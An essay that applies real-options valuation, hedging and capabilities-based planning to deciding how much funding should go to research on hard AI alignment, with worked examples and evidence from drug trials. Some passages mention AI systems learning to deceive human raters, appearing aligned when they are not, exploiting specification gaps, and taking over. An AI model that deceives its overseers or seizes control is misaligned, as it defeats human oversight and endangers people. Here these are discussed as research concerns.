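# Real options, tail-risk hedging and capabilities-based defence planning as models for funding alignment research

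## What does it mean to hedge alignment research?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers disagree about how hard this will be for systems much more capable than today's. Some expect refinements of current training methods to be enough, and others doubt that any method will work. The governments, foundations and companies that fund the research have to divide their money before anyone knows who is right.

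Investors and military planners have long faced similar decisions, and three of their methods are relevant here. Real-options valuation estimates the value of being able to expand or drop a project later. Tail-risk hedging means buying financial positions that pay out only in the event of rare, severe losses. In capabilities-based planning, defence ministries build forces that would be useful in many possible wars rather than only the one they predict.

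### How hard alignment might be

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an early account of the disagreement, describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can avert it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so people should not build one. Anthropic assigned no probabilities to the scenarios and declined to bet on any of them.

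The distinction that matters to a funder is between easy worlds, where present methods suffice, and hard worlds, where they do not. The intermediate and pessimistic scenarios are both hard worlds. Funding may produce a solution in the intermediate scenario, but in the pessimistic one it can at most produce evidence strong enough to persuade companies and governments to stop.

Martin (2023), in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, cut the same range more finely, building on a thread by Chris Olah of Anthropic. Martin defined alignment difficulty as the complexity and effort needed to make a system's behaviour conform to human values well enough to contain the danger. Each level of the scale in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* corresponds to the technique that would be enough:

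| Level | What would suffice |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing special: systems follow the common-sense meaning of their instructions |
| 2 | Training on human ratings of a system's behaviour |
| 3 | The same, with AI-generated ratings added to cover unusual cases |
| 4 | AI tools that help people supervise work too difficult for them to judge alone |
| 5 | Better methods of supervision, which AI systems help to invent |
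| 6 | Supervision that also inspects a system's internal workings |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how AI systems generalise what they learn |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the method behind current systems |
| 10 | Nothing: alignment is impossible |

Level 2 refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the world is at level 2, a project that gathers careful ratings over a wide range of situations is the kind of alignment research that suffices. The same project fails at level 8, because dangerous behaviour appears too quickly for anyone to respond, or only after release. Researchers therefore cannot learn by trial and error and need the theory beforehand. A mathematician working on that theory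 might contribute nothing if the world is at level 2.

Martin also pointed out that a technique can fall short of the level required and still make a system look aligned. If alignment is hard, money spent on better ratings may therefore fail to solve the problem and also hide it.

The order of the levels is in dispute. In the comments under Martin's post, John Wentworth argued that training on human feedback selects for answers that fool the people giving it, so prompting without such training would remain safe in somewhat harder worlds. Martin replied that feedback does better than prompting in easy worlds and worse only where deception arises by default. Another commenter, Joseph Bloom, doubted that anyone should describe an unknown world by the tools that would work in it, and compared this to ranking diseases by how hard they are to cure before understanding them. Martin conceded much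 of this and said he meant the scale to orient people in governance and strategy. That is a fair defence, but it means a funder can use the table to sort kinds of research by the worlds they are for, not to price them.

### What a 10% chance is worth

If a foundation's staff think alignment is probably easy and see a 10% chance that it is hard, most of the foundation's influence on whether a catastrophe happens still lies in the hard case. If alignment is easy, it will go tolerably well whatever the foundation funds, and Anthropic wrote that the stakes of its own work would be much lower in that case. Rounding the 10% down to zero would therefore leave out the case where the foundation's funding matters most.

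Suppose a £10 million research programme would lower the chance of catastrophe in the hard world by five percentage points. If the hard world has a 10% probability, the programme lowers the overall chance of catastrophe by 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or half a percentage point. Whether that justifies the spending depends on what a catastrophe would cost, what else £10 million could do, and whether the five-point estimate is credible. If hard alignment is hopeless, the reduction is zero and the programme is worth only the evidence it produces. Someone who also gives the hard world a 10% probability, but thinks the research more promising, could reasonably spend many times as much.

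### Options, hedges and insurance

The vocabulary for such decisions comes from finance. Suppose a couple planning a garden wedding expect a dry day, but pay the owner of a nearby hall £200 to keep it free so that they can rent it for £1,500 as late as that morning. They have bought an option, which is a right, without an obligation, to take a stated action later at a stated cost. The £200 is the premium, and they lose it whatever the weather. If it rains and they rent the hall, they exercise the option.

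The arrangement is also a hedge, a position taken because it does well when the main plan does badly. If the day is dry, the couple are £200 poorer, but that does not show they were wrong to pay.

*The Return on Investment in AI Ethics* (2023) defines a financial option as a small investment that buys the right to invest later. A real option gives the same kind of right over a project, such as a mine, a drug trial or a research programme, instead of a traded security. A buyer should pay no more for the option than the value it adds. In a worked example from *Option value, an introductory guide*, a firm's project is worth $600 if the firm must decide now and $773 if it can wait, so the firm should pay up to $173 for the right to wait.

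The couple could also buy insurance or a waterproof marquee. Insurance that refunds the caterer's bill after a washed-out party compensates for a loss that has occurred. The marquee is prevention, because it lowers the chance that rain spoils the party. Hiring the hall on a wet morning is also prevention, for the same reason.

Research on hard alignment is prevention too. A funder who keeps a small team working on the theory that level 8 calls for is paying a premium, and exercises the option by expanding the team into a large programme if evidence suggests that alignment is that hard. Insurance has no obvious counterpart when the loss is human extinction, since nobody would be left to receive a payout. The comparison with the hall also overstates how well research works as a hedge, because the hall already exists and can open the same day, whereas a research programme takes years to grow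 and may find nothing.

### Early proposals to spread the work

The idea of spreading alignment research over rival assumptions is older than either difficulty scale. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) started from uncertainty about what advanced AI would look like. If future systems resemble present ones, researchers should test the safety of those we have now, but if they do not, researchers have to derive safety properties from first principles. Krakovna placed research groups along this spectrum and looked for reasonable assumptions that few people were exploring, such as that AI would be built from many separately trained parts.

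She judged a line of research by whether it helps to cover the space of reasonable assumptions. "We need to hedge our bets", she wrote. She defended the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on that basis, arguing that no other group shared its combination of assumptions, although its theoretical programme was controversial.

Coverage is a guide to which assumptions should get some funding, but not to how much each should get. An assumption with a 2% chance of being true and one with a 40% chance both count as reasonable, and the argument doesn't establish how much more the second deserves, or at what cost the first stops being worth covering.

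A later proposal, posted on an internet forum for alignment researchers, was to divide labour in proportion to belief about how difficult alignment is. Someone who gives 75% to alignment being hard, 20% to its being easy and 5% to its being solved by default would want 75% of the intellectual effort to go into the worst case. The author offered this as a heuristic and would adjust it for people's talents and the time left. The proposal also includes a rudimentary option argument, which is that in some worlds a solution to the worst case arrives in time only if people are already working on it.

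Matching effort to belief sets how much effort each world gets without considering what that effort would achieve. The foundation's hard world gets 10% of the effort whether that would halve the danger or barely reduce it. A world that needs no further research still gets a share equal to its probability. The rule also leaves unclear whether the percentages apply to the foundation's effort or the whole field's. If AI companies already fund most of the work that suffices in easy worlds, because it also improves their products, a foundation that wants the whole field to put 10% of its effort into hard alignment might have to spend its entire budget on it.

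### What funders do now

The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, is an explicit portfolio of this kind. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million. The total had reached £27 million by the first awards, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications, which came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The winners work in fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. One project, from Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero, pairs a component that proposes hypotheses with another that checks them. Another, at Stanford, seeks to make the outcome of AI training easier to predict. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* dates the awards to 20 February 2026 and puts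 the 60 projects in eight countries. The £27 million works out at about £450,000 per project.

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the money, and its reasoning amounts to hedging. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that OpenAI's own work is largely on methods that scale with its models. It says outside research matters most if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale, and that this research should be uncorrelated with the work inside the companies.

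Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, made a similar case in an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Irving described two possible worlds. In "Adversaria", alignment is a security problem, and a capable system exploits any gap between what people specified and what they meant. In "Basinland", if training starts close enough to good behaviour, it can bring a system the rest of the way. Irving did not claim to know which world we live in. He described the fund as many disparate bets, any or all of which might fail, and thought that even if they did, it would be worth having proof that alignment is hard. The talk gives no odds for the two worlds and no budget for either.

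The future of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment fund is less certain than it looked in February, when the institute promised a second round for the summer. *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and puts the first round at over £27 million for over 60 projects. The institute considers a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, though it expects to run other academic grants.

Resolution, a new organisation that Irving leads, has a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, more than four times the Alignment Project's total at the exchange rate OpenAI used. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes it as Coefficient Giving's largest ever grant for AI safety. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* splits the sum into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing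 needs. A staged grant like this has the form of a real option, but its stated conditions concern Resolution's capacity to use the money, not new information about how hard alignment is.

### What the three models have priced so far

Economists and policy researchers have begun to apply all three models to AI, though mostly to related questions rather than the funding of alignment research. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote except for the preface, treats AI shares as a hedge for households whose income AI might displace. The risk of extinction makes the hedge less valuable, because the shares pay out only if people survive. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply capabilities-based planning to government crisis response. They write that the method "has yet to be applied seriously to AI", and their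 own pilot rates 13 of 65 government capabilities against a library of crises.

Real options have drawn more attention, mainly as a way to think about when to deploy. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence and finds that a catastrophe that would strike both gives neither a reason to wait. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a cap on how fast a developer may scale up a dangerous technology. Going slowly preserves the option to halt if bad news arrives. They put a value on restraint and consider research to reduce the danger only in an extension of their model.

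In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) comes closest to putting a price on difficulty. He asks what a regulator can promise without knowing the productivity of safety research, meaning how much protection a month of it provides. In his main scenario, the most advanced model, left unprotected, is about 57 times as dangerous per month as the regulator allows, so safety research must halve the danger almost six times. With all computing power devoted to it, each halving takes just under three months at Gan's benchmark productivity, so the whole task takes a little over 17 months, and the deadline allows 30. The regulator can therefore keep to both the risk limit and the deadline only if true productivity is at least 17/30, or 0.57, of the benchmark. In practice it must be higher, because the developer also needs computing power to build the model. This result shows how unproductive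 safety research can be before a policy fails, but not what a funder should pay today for the right to expand a line of research later.

People have argued informally that safety research has option value. In a discussion of *When is AI safety research harmful*, one argument was that people unsure about the research should continue it, because stopping a programme is much easier than starting one. A reader objected that the opposite is often true, because work that people earn their living from can be very hard to stop, especially when outsiders cannot judge it. Neither side estimated the option's value, and a short search in December 2026 found no published work that prices alignment research as an option.

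## When is a research programme worth more than its expected result?

A foundation can judge a research programme by its expected result, which is the sum of the possible benefits, each weighted by its probability, minus the cost. Companies calculate a project's net present value in the same way, but they also give less weight to later sums because money in hand can earn interest. The usual rule is to go ahead if the answer is positive and turn the project down if it is negative.

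Trigeorgis objects in *Real Options* that the calculation assumes managers will carry out a plan whatever they learn. He uses the example of an oil company with a one-year lease on undeveloped land. Suppose building costs $104 million, and in a year the project will be worth $180 million if the oil price has risen or $60 million if it has fallen, with equal chances. The average is $120 million, which is worth $100 million today at Trigeorgis's discount rate of 20%, so a company that builds now expects to lose $4 million. But the lease lets the company wait a year and build only if the price has risen, so the lease has value even though building now has an expected loss.

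Trigeorgis keeps the old calculation and adds a term to it:

expanded net present value = net present value of the fixed plan + value of the options

He describes several kinds of option, of which four matter most to someone paying for research.

| Option | What the oil company can do | What a research funder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | Wait for the oil price before building | Hold money back until it is clearer which research the world needs |
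| Stage | Build the roads, then decide about the processing plant | Pay for a pilot, then decide about the next phase |
| Expand | Pay extra to raise output if prices are high | Turn a small team into a large programme |
| Abandon | Sell the plant and equipment | Close the programme and move its people to other work |

Deferring a research programme costs a funder less than starting a small one, but it may leave nothing to expand later. Trigeorgis notes that an early project can look unprofitable in isolation and still be a prerequisite for later ones. If a foundation keeps £100 million in the bank while nobody trains in the theory it might need, it can afford a large programme but has no one to run it.

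### Where the theory came from

Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, wanted to explain why companies borrow less than they could. He argued that part of a company's value lies in investments it has not yet made and may never make. He compared such an opportunity to a call option, which is the right to buy an asset at a set price. The price here is the investment the company would have to make. The published version (1977) uses the term "real options."

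Myers also saw that the holder of a real option may fail to use it. Suppose a company with no other assets owes its lenders $30 million and can spend $100 million on a project worth $120 million. The project is worth doing, but the owners would put in $100 million and keep only $90 million after paying the lenders, so they turn it down. An option on a project is worth less when the people who decide have interests of their own. In research, this problem tends to keep projects going instead of stopping them.

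*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) opens with a government that is considering a canal through Everglades National Park. If the government waits, it can still build later, but if it builds, it cannot restore the ecology. It should therefore build only when the benefits exceed the costs by a margin. The paper derives this margin for a firm, which should wait to invest until a project that costs F is worth F × ε/(ε − 1). The number ε depends on the discount rate and on how fast and how erratically the project's value changes.

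In one of their cases, the discount rate is 2%, and the project's value has no trend but typically swings by about 14% a year. Then ε is 2, and the firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. If the benefits only equal the cost, the project has a net present value of zero, but the right to undertake it later is worth a quarter of the cost. That right is worth only about 6% of the cost if the project's value tends to shrink by 5% a year.

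Dixit and Pindyck (1994) gave the first detailed account of the theory as a whole in *Investment under Uncertainty*. They stressed that firms cannot undo most investments and must decide while the future is uncertain. Their example, the project worth $600 now and $773 with a year's wait, is a $1,600 factory whose product sells for $200 this year and will sell for either $300 or $100 from next year on. By waiting, the firm loses a year's sale but avoids building the factory if the price falls to $100. Pindyck (1990) had already observed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that most investment spending is largely irreversible. Research spending is an extreme case, since nobody can resell a failed theory.

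The firm in McDonald and Siegel's model pays nothing to keep its opportunity open, but a drug company exploring a new technology does pay, and so would a funder of hard-alignment research. McGrath and Nerkar treat a firm's first move into a new technological area as a real option because it gives the firm a somewhat proprietary chance to exploit the area further or leave it. Alignment research is less proprietary. If a foundation funds a small programme and publishes the results, a government can fund the expansion. This makes the option more useful to the world, but it also gives each funder a reason to let someone else pay for it.

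### A small programme as a premium

In an illustrative example, a funder assigns a probability of 0.3 to alignment being hard. A small programme costs £10 million now and has no direct benefit, but it trains the people a large programme would need. Expanding it later costs another £100 million. The funder values the results of the expanded programme at £250 million if alignment is hard and £50 million if it is easy. There is no market price to check those values against, and the example ignores interest.

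If a funder commits to both stages now, the expected benefit is 0.3 × 250 + 0.7 × 50 = £110 million. The cost is also £110 million, so the plan's expected net value is zero.

Now suppose the funder pays for the small programme and then sees the result of a perfect test of whether alignment is hard. If it is hard, the funder expands and gains 250 − 100 = £150 million. If it is easy, the funder stops, because expanding would cost £100 million and return only £50 million. The expected value is 0.3 × 150 − 10 = £35 million. The fixed plan was worth zero, so all of this value comes from the right to choose. The £10 million spent on the small programme is the premium for that right, and the funder could pay up to £45 million without expecting a loss.

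No such test exists, so this example uses one that is right 80% of the time, whether alignment is hard or easy. The funder expands the programme when the result is "hard". The probability that alignment is hard and the test detects it is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability that alignment is easy but the result is "hard" is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The expected value is therefore 0.24 × 150 − 0.14 × 50 − 10 = £19 million. The test's errors reduce it by £16 million, partly because the funder sometimes expands when alignment is easy and partly because it sometimes doesn't expand when alignment is hard.

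A coin flip gives no information. A funder who expanded only on heads would lose £5 million on average, so it would be better to ignore the coin and stick to the fixed plan of expanding anyway, which is worth zero. Following a test that is right with probability q, where q is between 0.5 (a coin flip) and 1 (certainty), is worth 80q − 45 in millions of pounds. This is positive only if q is above about 0.56, so the test doesn't have to be very good.

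That tolerance depends on the funder's starting belief. If the probability of the hard world is 0.1 instead of 0.3, committing to both stages loses £40 million. The small programme is barely worth funding with a perfect test, at a value of £5 million. With the 80% test it loses £7 million, because most of the "hard" results are false alarms. At these costs and benefits, this funder needs a test that is right about 92% of the time to break even. Option value is a weaker argument for sceptical funders than people sometimes suppose, unless the benefits in the hard world are much larger than £250 million.

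### Why uncertainty can raise the value

Suppose the expanded programme's value differs more between the two worlds, but the average stays the same. The programme is now worth £350 million if alignment is hard and about £7 million if it is easy. The expected benefit is still £110 million, and a funder who commits to both stages still breaks even. But the value of the option with a perfect test rises from £35 million to £65 million.

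| What the funder can do (£ million) | Worth 250 if hard, 50 if easy | Worth 350 if hard, about 7 if easy |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to both stages now | 0 | 0 |
| Decide after a coin flip | 0 | 0 |
| Decide after a test that is right 80% of the time | 19 | 37 |
| Decide after a perfect test | 35 | 65 |

The wider spread adds £100 million to the good outcome, which at a probability of 0.3 is worth £30 million. It also takes about £43 million from the bad outcome, which at a probability of 0.7 is a loss of £30 million. For a committed funder, the two cancel. A funder who can decline to expand keeps the gain and avoids the loss, because they never start the large programme in the easy world.

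A research programme is worth more than its expected result only if the funder can learn from evidence and then choose not to expand. Even a perfect test adds no value if the funder has made a binding promise to expand, and complete freedom adds none without evidence about when to use it, however wide the spread of outcomes. The outcomes must also fall on either side of the £100 million cost. If the expanded programme were worth £120 million in the hard world and about £106 million in the easy one, the funder would expand in both, so the test would not affect the decision.

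McDonald and Siegel also find that, when investors are indifferent to risk, more variable benefits make the opportunity more valuable and increase the margin the firm should wait for before investing. They add that the result can reverse when investors are risk-averse.

A funder may also be unsure whether research would achieve anything in the hard world. Suppose the £250 million is the average of two equally likely cases, in which the research is worth £500 million or nothing. If the small programme shows only whether alignment is hard, the option is still worth £35 million. If it also shows whether the research can succeed, the funder expands only in the 15% of cases where the result is worth £500 million, and the option is worth 0.15 × 400 − 10 = £50 million. The extra £15 million is a reason to use a small programme to test whether an approach can work, as well as to keep a team together.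 In either case, the evidence has to arrive early enough for the large programme to matter.

### The option to stop

The forum argument that research is easier to stop than to start relies on the option to abandon. McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986) applies the same analysis to scrapping a project as to starting one. An owner should not scrap a project as soon as it is worth slightly more as scrap, because its value may recover. Similarly, a funder may be right to keep a weak programme for a while, because closing a research group is hard to reverse once people leave and take what they know with them.

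How long to keep funding a research programme depends partly on what the funder could recover by ending it. Trigeorgis points out that general-purpose equipment has a higher resale value than specialised equipment, which makes the option to abandon a project more valuable. In a research programme, computers and good programmers can move to other work, but ten years' expertise in one theory may have no other use.

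Patience is worthwhile only if the funder stops when the evidence is bad enough, and the objection on the forum was that paid programmes can be very hard to stop. In the worked example with a perfect test, suppose pressure from staff and supporters gives the programme a 50% chance of expanding after the test shows that alignment is easy. The option's value then falls from £35 million to £17.5 million. If the programme always expands, the value is zero, because nobody acts on the test the funder paid for.

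A milder failure is that the programme stays small but never closes. If it costs £10 million a year and the easy world has a probability of 0.7, each unnecessary year costs £7 million on average, so five such years use up the £35 million.

### Do organisations stop weak research?

Drug development is the best example to study, because companies pay for it in stages, can stop after each one, and can measure the results. Phase I trials test a drug's safety on a few dozen people, Phase II trials also test whether it works, and Phase III trials may involve thousands of patients. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) gives average costs at large companies of $15.2 million, $23.5 million and $86.3 million for the three phases, in year-2000 dollars.

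Most drug candidates never finish development. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry benchmark of 10% for success in clinical development. But a high failure rate does not prove that companies stop the weak drugs, or stop them in time. Epistemic AI (2026), a company that sells analysis of clinical trials, found that strategic business decisions were the leading reason for ending Phase III trials, and a company can drop a drug that works when its strategy changes.

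Guedj and Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002 to compare which firms stopped development and which continued. Some were established companies, and others were young firms that had never brought a drug to market. A young firm often has only one or two drugs in development, so if it drops one, its managers may lose their company or the use of their expertise. Guedj and Scharfstein expected such managers to continue when the evidence was too weak to justify it.

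The young firms took 61.4% of their drugs from Phase I to Phase II within two years, and the established companies 45.3%. Tumours shrank in 6% of patients in the young firms' Phase II trials, against 12% in the established companies' trials. Only 13.6% of the young firms' Phase II drugs went on to Phase III within three years, against 34.9% for the established companies. The pattern was strongest among young firms with plenty of cash, which took 75.6% of their drugs into Phase II but only one of those 31 drugs on to Phase III.

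Guedj and Scharfstein's explanation, that managers were reluctant to give up their only project, fits both the young firms' poor results and their tendency to advance more of their drugs in the first place. Worse drugs or less skill in running trials could explain only the poor results. The firms usually stopped after Phase II, one stage too late, so the mistake cost them that trial but not the far more expensive Phase III.

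An alignment institute with one theory and several years' money in the bank is much like a young drug firm with plenty of cash. A funder that supports many lines of research is more like an established company, because it can close one line without putting itself out of work. This is a reason for the funder, not the institute, to decide on expansion, and to release money in stages.

A funder that supports many lines of research can still hold on to one because of what it has already spent. Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, studied more than 10,000 clinical trial projects that American companies began between 1985 and 2019. The longer a trial phase ran past its planned length, the less likely the company was to drop the drug. The usual chance of termination was 31%, and a delay one standard deviation longer lowered it by 4 percentage points, even though a delay costs money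 that the company cannot recover and should not make the drug more attractive.

Guenzel and Liu found no link between delay and several measures of a drug's quality or its expected sales, which suggests that the delays had not taught the companies something good about their drugs. When they isolated delays caused by busier trial sites, they found a similar effect. That test assumes that a crowded site affects the decision to continue only by slowing the trial, which is plausible but impossible to prove. A lack of other drugs to develop did not explain the result. The effect of delay was twice as large when the same chief executive was in charge at the start and end of the phase.

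The extra persistence had a drawback, because companies with delayed projects started fewer new ones, especially for other diseases. But among drugs for diseases with no existing treatment, delay made it more likely that the company would eventually bring the drug to market. Stubbornness can therefore help where other people have given up, and some would describe theoretical alignment research that way. However, a funder can decide in advance to be patient and set a limit, which is different from continuing because it has already spent so much.

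It is especially hard to know when to stop funding new ideas. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, found that novel drug candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire successful drugs later. They are also harder to evaluate, because less established science stands behind them. In the worked example, this means the test is least accurate for the projects that could teach us the most. A funder who insists on clear early results will tend to keep projects that refine human ratings and close those that look for a new theory, regardless of which is needed.

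Companies can become stricter about which projects they pursue. In an August interview with Pharmaceutical Executive (2026), the analyst Dan Chancellor said that the 25 largest drug companies had slowed the creation of new drug projects by 32% over five years, while their research spending rose by 45%. He attributed the slowdown to tighter selection before companies commit serious money, and considered it a good sign that projects were failing earlier.

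A public funder can also use these options. Staff at the US Department of Energy's Advanced Research Projects Agency – Energy (ARPA-E) can abandon, shrink or expand the projects they support. Unlike with traditional grants, a manager can quickly end a project that makes no progress, according to *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* in Physics Today. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, examined the agency's internal records to see how staff used this power. Staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that staff had cut produced fewer short-term results than others that ended up a similar size, which suggests that staff were cutting the weaker ones.

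ARPA-E's managers could do this because stopping projects was part of their job, and they stayed employed when a project ended. Their habits would only partly suit a funder of hard-alignment research, because they reacted most to bad news about a project, whereas the funder in the worked example gains only by expanding quickly on news that alignment is hard.

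## How could a funder price research for a world where alignment is hard?

In the example of a £10 million programme that a funder could later expand, the value of the expanded programme was an assumption. A trader pricing an option on a company's shares has to assume less, because most of the numbers come from the market.

### The inputs of an option price

Traders commonly start from the Black-Scholes formula, which takes five inputs: the value of the underlying asset (S), the cost of exercising the option (K), how much the asset's value tends to vary in a year (its volatility, σ), the time until the option expires (T) and the interest rate (r).

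option price = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

Here d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T), d₂ = d₁ − σ√T, and N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d.

Borison (2003), in *Real Options Analysis*, applied the formula to an undeveloped gas field in the western United States. A firm could buy and develop the field now for $175 million, or pay $20 million for the right to do so in two years. Borison valued the field by comparing it with Newfield, a listed gas producer worth $1.88 billion with 12 times the field's reserves, which put the field at $157 million. With the other inputs in the table, N(d₁) is about 0.516 and N(d₂) about 0.377, so the option is worth 81 − 62 = $19 million, $1 million less than its price.

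| Input | Gas field | Research on hard alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the asset | $157 million, from Newfield's share price | Benefit of the expanded programme; no market price |
| Exercise cost | $175 million | Cost of the expansion; a funder can estimate it |
| Volatility | 25% a year, from Newfield's shares and options | How far new evidence could change the benefit; no price history |
| Time to expiry | Two years, by contract | Time until the research would come too late; unknown |
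| Interest rate | 3% | The same market rate |

Only the exercise cost and the interest rate have good counterparts in alignment research, though time to expiry has a rough one. Gan sets his deadline by adding two estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group expects the final stage of AI development to take 18 months at full speed, and it thinks a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. But no contract fixes the date, and a funder could be wrong about it by years.

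The value of the asset is a bigger problem. It depends on how productive safety research is, and Gan points out that nobody has measured this. A funder also couldn't observe any equivalent of volatility. The formula assumes that values change in many small random steps, but opinion about alignment could change abruptly after a single experiment.

### Why the formula needs a market

Suppose a share costs £100 today and will be worth either £130 or £90 in a year, and that borrowing is free. An option to buy the share for £110 will pay £20 if the price rises and nothing if it falls. An investor can get the same result without the option by borrowing £45 and buying half a share for £50. The half share will be worth £65 or £45, which leaves £20 or nothing once the investor has repaid the loan.

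This copy of the option costs the investor £5, so the option must cost £5 too. If it sold for £6, traders could sell options, buy copies and keep £1 on each without risk. Black and Scholes extended the argument to a share whose price moves continuously, which means the trader has to keep adjusting the copy. The first term of their formula is the value of the shares in the copy, and the second is the loan.

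The calculation does not use the probability that the share will rise. An investor who thinks a rise has a 90% chance and one who thinks it has a 30% chance should both accept a price of £5, because both can buy the copy. Research on hard alignment has no such copy, because no traded asset gains a known amount in exactly the circumstances where the research would be useful. A funder who thinks there is a 30% chance that alignment is hard will therefore value the research differently from one who thinks the chance is 3%, and no trader can profit from the disagreement.

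Borison doubted that copies exist for most corporate projects either, because he saw little reason why a particular factory or research project should rise and fall with a particular share. He also priced the gas option in two other ways that practitioners recommend. An industry rule of thumb for the value of gas reserves, combined with a volatility of 30%, put the field at $225 million and the option at $71 million. The firm's own forecasts of reserves and prices put them at $322 million and $113 million. The firm should buy nothing under the first method, the option under the rule of thumb, and the field itself under its own forecasts.

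Some finance scholars think the missing copy matters less. *Real Options Analysis and the Assumptions of Corporate Finance* calls the objection unfounded wherever a manager already accepts net present value, because net present value also estimates what an untraded project would be worth to investors. This is a reasonable defence for a company whose shareholders want it to maximise its market value. A foundation that wants to prevent a catastrophe doesn't have that aim, so a hypothetical market price would be of little use to it even if someone could calculate one.

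Economists call a market incomplete if traders cannot copy every payoff in it. *Nontraded Assets Presentation* (2022) notes that an option in such a market has no unique price. To choose one, an analyst has to specify someone's preferences or assume that investors receive no reward for bearing certain risks.

When no relevant market exists, *Much Ado About Options?* (Smith, 1999) recommends calculating an investment's expected value and discounting it at the risk-free interest rate. In practice this means drawing a decision tree, which sets out the choices and chance events in order and gives a probability for each chance outcome. *Valuing Risky Projects* (Smith and Nau) showed that decision trees and option pricing give consistent results when analysts apply both correctly. A funder therefore loses nothing by using a tree, and can see which probabilities the answer depends on. Putting guesses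 into the Black-Scholes formula gives an equally subjective answer, but one that could be mistaken for a market price.

### What society should pay to lower the risk

Economists have tried to estimate the benefit of reducing AI risk from the value that people place on their own lives. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million per life that US government agencies use when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head.

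In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing a risk of extinction that arrives once, at the end of a period. Jones's baseline assumptions are:

- The risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and the period lasts ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of the risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

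The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP, or about $13,000 per American, every year for ten years. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3% of GDP, and if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, it falls to 5.9%. Giving weight to one future generation the size of the present population raises the figure to 29.5%.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in 33% of the runs it was zero. Spending is worthwhile only if the product of three numbers is above 1: the value of the lives threatened by the removable risk, measured in years of GDP, the share of that risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, and the number of years. In the baseline, this is 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3. If spending were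 a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and society should spend nothing.

This sensitivity matters for hard alignment because the effectiveness figure is an assumption. Research on hard alignment is probably less effective per pound than the average safety measure, but the risk is also higher if alignment is hard. In Jones's test, a fivefold drop in effectiveness and a fivefold rise in risk cancel out. His results are therefore a good argument that society spends too little on AI risk as a whole, but they don't show how much of that spending should go to hard alignment.

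*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work of this kind assumes misaligned superintelligence would harm people. Someone who doubts that assumption can use a lower initial risk in Jones's model. At an initial risk of 0.1%, with the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the best policy is to spend nothing.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. If people keep control, the economy grows by 1.75% a year. If AI takes over, growth reaches 30% a year, but there is some chance that everyone dies immediately. With a discount rate of 3% and what they consider a realistic aversion to risk, the planner should accept AI takeover only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%.

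That threshold depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Growiec and Prettner measure this with a parameter, θ, which they set at 1.5. If θ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good life can get, and faster growth can do little for people already near it. If θ is 1, there is no ceiling, and the planner accepts up to a 45% chance of extinction. If θ is 2, the planner accepts a chance of only about 0.001%.

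The threshold depends just as much on how far current consumption is above the level at which life has no value. The results in Growiec and Prettner imply that it is about 47,000 times that level, which already puts people within 1% of the ceiling. If it were 47 times that level, the same equations would give a threshold of about 9% instead of 0.28%. The 0.28% figure is better read as the result of one set of assumptions than as a safety standard.

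A funder who adopted 0.28% as a standard would need research to be extremely reliable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment is hard, and that building advanced AI in that case without a solution means extinction. Research would then need more than a 97% chance of success to bring the overall risk below the threshold. If nobody can promise that, a planner applying the standard would decide not to build the system.

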